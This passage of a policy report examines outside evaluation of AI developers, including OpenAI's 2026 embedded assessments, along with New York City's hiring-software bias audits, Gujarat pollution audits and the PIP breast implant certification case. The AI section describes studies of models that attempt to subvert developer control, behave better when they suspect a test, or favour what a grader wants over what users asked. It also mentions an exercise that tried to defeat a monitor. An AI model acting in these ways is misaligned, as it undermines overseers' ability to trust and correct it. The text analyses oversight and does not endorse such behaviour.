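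Apollo's other points support embedding more directly. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, they depend on whether its monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Evaluators can't learn this from a copy of the model, whether they get it early or late. METR collected some of this information from four companies in its spring pilot without joining their staff, but evaluators who rely on sending questions have to know what to ask.

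Models' awareness of being tested is another reason for assessors to examine OpenAI's internal records. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, records of its ordinary work for OpenAI's staff are better evidence than another test, and only OpenAI has them. Training records matter too. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to want over what users had asked for. Such a tendency is much easier to understand from a series of checkpoints than from the last one alone.

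Still, embedded evaluators might have missed the Hugging Face problem too. They would have had to check whether the test environment was sealed, and an evaluator studying training data inside the company has little more reason to do that than one outside. None of the four assessments announced in November appears to be mainly about containment, although two look at monitoring. Apollo has shown that testing the finished model is not enough, but it has not shown that embedding evaluators would be enough.

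Apollo also has an interest in the matter, since it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. It concedes in *All Science Papers*, a page that collects its research, that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can develop those skills by working with several developers. A group can only do this if such reviews become normal across the industry.

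### The four assessments

OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has its own subject.

**Apollo Research** is to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them or over their successors. It planned to send six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is two person-years, nearly four times the effort METR put into its assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is meant to check:

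- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

OpenAI said that, for the first of two stages, it would provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and conversations with researchers. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

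**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within this run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring, following an earlier exercise in which METR tried to defeat a monitor.

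**Transluce** will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says neither it nor its staff will accept payment. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply devices and a temporary workspace. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

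**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, meaning that an outsider lends expertise rather than checking a claim. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would, but the four names under the heading "embedded assessments" do not represent four independent checks.

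### The terms they work under

OpenAI published a common protocol for the four, and two of the assessors have explained how parts of it apply to them.

**Scope.** OpenAI and the assessor agree in advance on what the assessment covers, but the assessor can ask for more later. This is practical, since nobody can list every useful document beforehand. In Transluce's case, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, so the company under review controls how far the assessor can follow an unexpected lead.

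The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and can read their raw intermediate reasoning. It also gets selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It may also run some of its own tests. This is more access than most outside evaluators have had, and it should let Transluce compare the results of OpenAI's tests with what the models did.

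The protocol includes disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods, which presumably limit how soon people can move between the two sides. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. It is reasonable for a company to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but it could also use that power to keep out a harsh critic, and outsiders would have difficulty telling.

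Screening individuals doesn't address ties between the organisations. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, Goodfire is in an odd position assessing a developer that recently wanted to buy it, particularly if another offer is possible.

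If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it first goes to its contact there, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, which lets it bypass a manager who wants to hide a problem. But nobody outside OpenAI's structure can settle a dispute, and to side with Transluce, the committee would have to rule against its own company.

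**Redaction.** OpenAI sees the reports before publication and can ask for confidential material to be removed. Apollo says this material can include the evidence behind its conclusions, but that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful, but a company that wants to hide an unfavourable finding can often justify a redaction by pointing to confidential material in it.

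Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its public report will cover only released models, while the board committee will receive the full version. This is the most troubling term in the agreements, because Apollo's argument for embedding is about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models, and Transluce could not tell the public if it found any.

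OpenAI can also ask an assessor to postpone publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI published for assessors on September 22 included time to fix findings before they become public. Security researchers have long delayed publication for this purpose, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reasoning applies better to a flaw in a safeguard than to a finding that a model deceives its testers, which gives an attacker little to use and which customers or regulators may want to know about at once.

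### Conversations with employees

Assessors get less out of access to documents and models if they don't know where to look, and employees can tell them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

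Apollo can talk freely only to employees on a list that OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo also may not publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong or may present one team's experience as the whole company's. But OpenAI can also decline to confirm something true. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the employee said.

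These rules are harder to accept because, weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed members of its safety team who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation and accused them of sharing confidential information with METR. Forlini (2026) reported on October 9 in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees had answered the allegations in a public letter. OpenAI responded with a memo to its staff and a public statement.

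Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting the industry regulate itself. The case for OpenAI is that no company can let each employee decide what to pass to outsiders, even well-meaning ones. An evaluator can also lose the information it receives.

What the remaining employees concluded from the dismissals matters more to evaluators than which side was right. An employee who has noticed something worrying now knows that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they had told an evaluator. Even if those colleagues broke a legitimate rule, someone who is unsure what they are allowed to say will probably keep quiet.

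The November protocol could help with this, because employees on the approved list have explicit permission to talk. It doesn't help employees whom OpenAI left off the list, whether by oversight or by choice. Such an employee may know about a problem nobody has asked about, but can't discuss it in any detail with Apollo without OpenAI learning of the contact. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

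One remedy would be an anonymous channel from employees to assessors, with a promise that OpenAI will not punish anyone for using it in good faith. OpenAI could still control what the assessors publish and would lose only the ability to know which employees had spoken to them.

### The right to describe the limits

Assessors need to be able to tell readers what they could not see. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will publish which access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions in the format of the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which should make them easier to compare with those of other evaluators.

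An earlier episode shows what can happen without such a right. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems to test AI models. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Most people who followed the subject learned of OpenAI's support only in January 2025, after an online post drew attention to it.

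OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

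None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version of the model, ran with less computing power, and was tested on a somewhat different set of problems. The earlier score was still weaker evidence than it seemed in December, when readers took it as a result on an independent test and could not allow for the sponsor's access because they did not know about it.

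The November agreements are much better on disclosure. The public knew who the assessors were before most of the work began, and Transluce and Apollo have described their main restrictions. This lets readers discount a finding appropriately, but it does not replace missing evidence.

### Employee-like access

The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's employees can read Slack and talk to colleagues without prior approval, while the assessors see selected material on an agreed question. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has access much closer to an employee's.

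Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he finds that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord of September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. He worries that the company is backing away from that pledge, and hopes the pilot will instead be a step towards fulfilling it.

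OpenAI gives several reasons for starting small. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and use them to help establish good practice. OpenAI also says that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it matches access to what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

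A small team with a precise question and the right records may learn more in four months than a team with a company badge but no plan. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around checking specific safety claims. But assessors can answer a narrow question only if their access is wide enough, and Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about that access by early December.

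Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that the company was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

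The two statements do not quite contradict each other. The announced plan had two stages, so Chen may mean that access would begin narrowly and grow, while Meinke objected to a limit on the whole project. If OpenAI intends to widen access, it could settle much of the dispute by publishing when and how.

With only a partial view, Apollo can't do what it was brought in to do. It could disprove one of the four claims, that models have never attempted subversion, because a single clear attempt would refute it. Confirming the claims takes much more. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

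A simple calculation shows how demanding the claim about internal use is, even under good conditions. Suppose Apollo reads *n* randomly chosen records of internal use and would recognise any attempt at subversion. If a fraction *p* of all records contain an attempt, the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If about 3/*n* of all records contain an attempt, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* records is 5%. So if Apollo read 10,000 randomly sampled records and found nothing, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 contain an attempt. If OpenAI had a million such records, up to about 300 could still contain one. Records from one part of one model's training would not support this conclusion, because they are not a sample of internal use.

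The dispute also bears on OpenAI's political position. According to Faisal, the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has pointed to outside assessors such as Apollo as the alternative. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. But OpenAI chose these assessors itself, and less than three weeks after the announcement, one of them was objecting to the access it had been given.

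## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and kept some control over what the assessors saw, whereas New York City made outside validation compulsory for a simpler kind of AI. Since July 5, 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems before.

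### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs attached to an office there. Such a tool might take a résumé and produce a score, ranking, label or recommendation. Most employers lease their tools from specialist vendors.

Whether the law applies depends on how heavily the employer relies on the tool. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies only if the employer uses the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt.

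The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay its fee.

At minimum, the auditor must calculate an "impact ratio" for each group of candidates, defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor first finds the share of each group that advances, if the tool selects candidates, or that scores above the median, if the tool scores them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the ratio. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

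The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each group, and the source of the data. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not define whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total penalty for breaking it is unclear. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the law.

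### Working out an impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to an invented employer, and its software decides who gets an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. US federal enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, calls this four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. The tool in this example falls just short of 0.8, and selecting three more women would have brought it up to that level.

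Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer complies by publishing its result whether the ratio is 0.75 or 0.25. DCWP's sample audit, of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. A low ratio could still be used against the employer under other discrimination laws.

Missing data can also make the ratio misleading. Suppose 30 more people applied without stating their sex, and none of them advanced. The auditor must report how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 30 were men, the true ratio would be about 0.86, and if all were women, about 0.63. This amount of missing data is realistic, since DCWP's sample audit of a selection tool leaves out about 9% of applicants for a similar reason. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits and found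 that, depending on who the missing people were, the tools could often breach the four-fifths rule.

The impact ratio for scoring tools can also mislead because it compares the share of each group scoring above the median, and employers rarely interview everyone above it. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the required metrics for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

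### What a job seeker could find

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

An outsider can't tell why an employer has posted no audit. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have had an audit done and kept the results private. The researchers called this problem "null compliance", and because of it they did not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said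 it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but could not establish why.

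Selective publication seems the most likely explanation. An employer that posts a bad ratio gives evidence to the EEOC and to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. A careful lawyer might well advise against posting a bad ratio, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for posting nothing, which is at most $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation per day.

The Cornell sample leaned towards professional jobs, so compliance may have been different elsewhere. But Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely and did not find many more audits. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing the 116 audits they analysed. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

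### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, describe the review's method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP and two other city agencies, read DCWP's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had already checked.

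DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. A single company may account for more than one potential violation, and the Comptroller's findings are not legal rulings.

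Still, borderline calls cannot explain a difference this large. These 32 companies were probably among the more diligent, because they had published something. The comparison does not cover employers that published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the 311 line misrouted 75% of test calls, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Fixing the phone line would only partly solve the problem, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone whether the law covers that software.

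The Comptroller also found that DCWP had mostly ignored its own enforcement workbook and the technical help available from the city's technology office. In June 2025, Mayuga, who then ran DCWP, had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). DCWP was therefore poorly equipped to judge the auditors' work, and no other body was checking it.

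Sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no such power. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could act without a complaint but rarely did. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, since DCWP had reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative.

### What the city has done since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools.

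It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up another way to find violators. It also would not commit to investigating all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some. This refusal is hard to defend, since the Comptroller had already done much of the work.

Sam Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and the law firm tells its clients to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

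This could mean much tougher enforcement of Local Law 144. But most of the recent initiatives that WilmerHale lists concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to bias audits. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a public report on how algorithmic hiring tools affect employees but does not change the existing exemptions.

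The federal standards that the city borrowed are under threat. The city's rule takes its race and sex categories from a form that large employers file with the EEOC every year. In July 2026, ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* reported that the Trump administration wanted to abolish that requirement. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency was close to dropping its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios, but a bad ratio would then carry less legal risk, which has been the main reason for employers to care about it.

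### Coverage, data and the auditors' competence

The law's most serious gap is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), from the state's society of accountants, quotes the researcher Jacob Metcalf saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion". An early version of the rule would have covered most hiring tools, but the final version is narrower. According to Ben Fichter, whose company ConductorAI had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, many employers say that their tool doesn't entirely replace human judgment. Two employers can lease identical software and have different duties because their managers describe its role differently. To challenge such a claim, an inspector would have to find out how those managers weigh the score.

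Auditors also depend on information that others hold. The law binds employers, but the vendor usually has the model and its training data. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out certain periods of historical data, provided the summary discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing company, list data reliability among the law's main difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

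The rules also let employers pool their data with that of other customers of the same vendor, which can hide one employer's bad result. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and each advances 40 of the men. Nine of them also advance 40 women, but the tenth advances only 24, so its selection rate for women is 0.60 times its rate for men. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the tenth employer can publish that figure as its audit result.

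The city's rule sets detailed requirements for auditors' independence but none for their competence, and no body accredits them. The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution in which third-party auditors reported false data.

Accrediting auditors should be easier here than accrediting evaluators of frontier models, because the city already prescribes the formula auditors must use. An accreditor could give an applicant a dataset with records missing or selectively removed and check whether the applicant notices. Federal and EU plans for AI evaluators have to deal with less settled methods.

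### The case for the law

Before 2023 there was no public record of how hiring software treated different groups of applicants, and little market for auditing it. Both now exist. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the published results into an open dataset that anyone can check or extend. The law also requires every employer with a covered tool to disclose a minimum set of figures, which employers may not redact on the grounds of commercial sensitivity. In that respect, the public gets more from a New York bias audit than it got from METR's assessment of Anthropic, although the subject of the audit is far simpler.

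The public record also helped expose the weak enforcement. DCWP and the Comptroller examined 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had found the audits online. Without the requirement to publish audits, the Comptroller would have had little to compare with DCWP's findings.

This is a good argument for making employers publish audits, but a weaker argument that the audits protect job seekers. The public record is incomplete and probably makes the software look fairer than it is. The city appears to keep no central collection, and Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the previous year's, so the old results were lost unless someone had saved them. The city could fix much of this cheaply by having employers file every audit with DCWP.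 If it also required a signed explanation from any employer that uses hiring software but claims an exemption, inspectors could begin to tell exempt employers from non-compliant ones.

Other states have not copied the audit requirement so far. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that requires employers to notify people about automated tools but not to audit them. Under that law, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The Illinois law gives employers a stronger reason to fix a biased tool than New York City's law does, but it doesn't require them to publish the figures that would help an applicant prove the bias.

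## Pollution audits and breast implants: who pays the checker and who answers

Employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software, and AI developers choose most of the outsiders who test their models. Critics suspect that this makes the findings more lenient, but they have little data from AI to prove it, and no court seems to have decided what an AI evaluator owes the public. There is evidence on both questions from outside AI. An experiment in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, and a German company faced a decade of lawsuits after it certified a fraudulent maker of breast implants.

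### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An audit firm visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the system had on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for filing inaccurate reports.

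Even so, plants shopped for lenient auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to have the requirement scrapped, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the audits.

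### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
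- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

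A 20% re-check rate is more of a threat than it sounds. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that the colleges will re-check at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that had stayed in it, without warning the auditors. This gave them two readings of the same pollutant at each plant, one from the auditor and one from the college. Honestly reported readings can differ because emissions vary from day to day, but the auditors' readings should then sometimes be higher than the colleges' and sometimes lower.

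Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and placed 73% in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% of readings above the limit and 19% in that band. The auditors were apparently making up figures that were legal but not conspicuously good, since careless measurement would not produce such a cluster. They even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, probably because inventing an ordinary figure was cheaper than measuring.

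Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. But 39% of the particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the re-checks, so some misreporting continued.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them. The terms of the job made a large difference to what the same firm reported, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. This may be the most useful finding for AI, where developers and evaluators often cite an evaluator's reputation as evidence that its work is sound.

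About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

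Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Accurate audits evidently changed a plant's behavior only if it expected a serious penalty.

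### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Assignment, central pay and re-checks all began together at the same plants, and there were too few plants to test each one separately.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-checking. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. An auditor the plant can't dismiss would still need a fee that covers the laboratory work.

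Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while it stayed flat at plants under the old system. However, the bonus began at every plant under the new system at the same time, so another change around the new year could have contributed. The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. After the colleges had re-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm's reports on plants under the old system became more accurate.

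The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for combining independent assignment, adequate pay and re-checks, but weak evidence for a reform that includes only one of them.

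### What TÜV Rheinland certified at PIP

The Gujarat auditors knew they were filing false reports. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, presents a different problem because its certifier says PIP deceived it too.

Under the EU directive then in force, a notified body had to approve PIP's arrangements before PIP could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them. A notified body is a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before sale. PIP asked TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company based in Cologne, to do this. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, records that TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined PIP's design file and certified the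 design in March 2004.

TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that TÜV never tested the implants and that the law required it to certify only PIP's quality management system. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an AI company, the approval mainly covered how the manufacturer ran its business. TÜV also certified the implants' design, but the implants PIP sold did not match it.

Doctors and patients could easily take the CE mark as a judgment of the implant. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes Mario Ceravolo, of an association of Italian doctors in aesthetic medicine: "We were tricked by a product that carried the CE label".

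The design file specified a silicone gel from the American company NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unauthorised gel. Its staff deleted the purchases of this gel from the company's database and hid the gel when they heard that an audit was coming. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that TÜV made 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules.

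PIP did not falsify one part of its records, its purchases of the authorised gel. These fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none of the gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it.

The fraud came out in March 2010, when France's medical products regulator inspected PIP and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports that the implants also ruptured at an abnormal rate. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have them removed as a precaution. By then, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them. PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, and a French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

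### The claims against the certifier

PIP had no money left for its victims. According to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study, PIP's insurance covered only €3 million, or about €460 per victim. Claims against surgeons could not make up the difference. The women and their lawyers therefore looked for a solvent defendant, and TÜV Rheinland was an obvious candidate.

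In November 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in a case brought by about 1,600 women and several distributors. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned this ruling in July 2015, finding that TÜV had "respected the obligations incumbent upon it as a certifying organization" (Reuters, *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case*, 2015). In the court's view, TÜV had no duty to take samples of the implants or have them tested.

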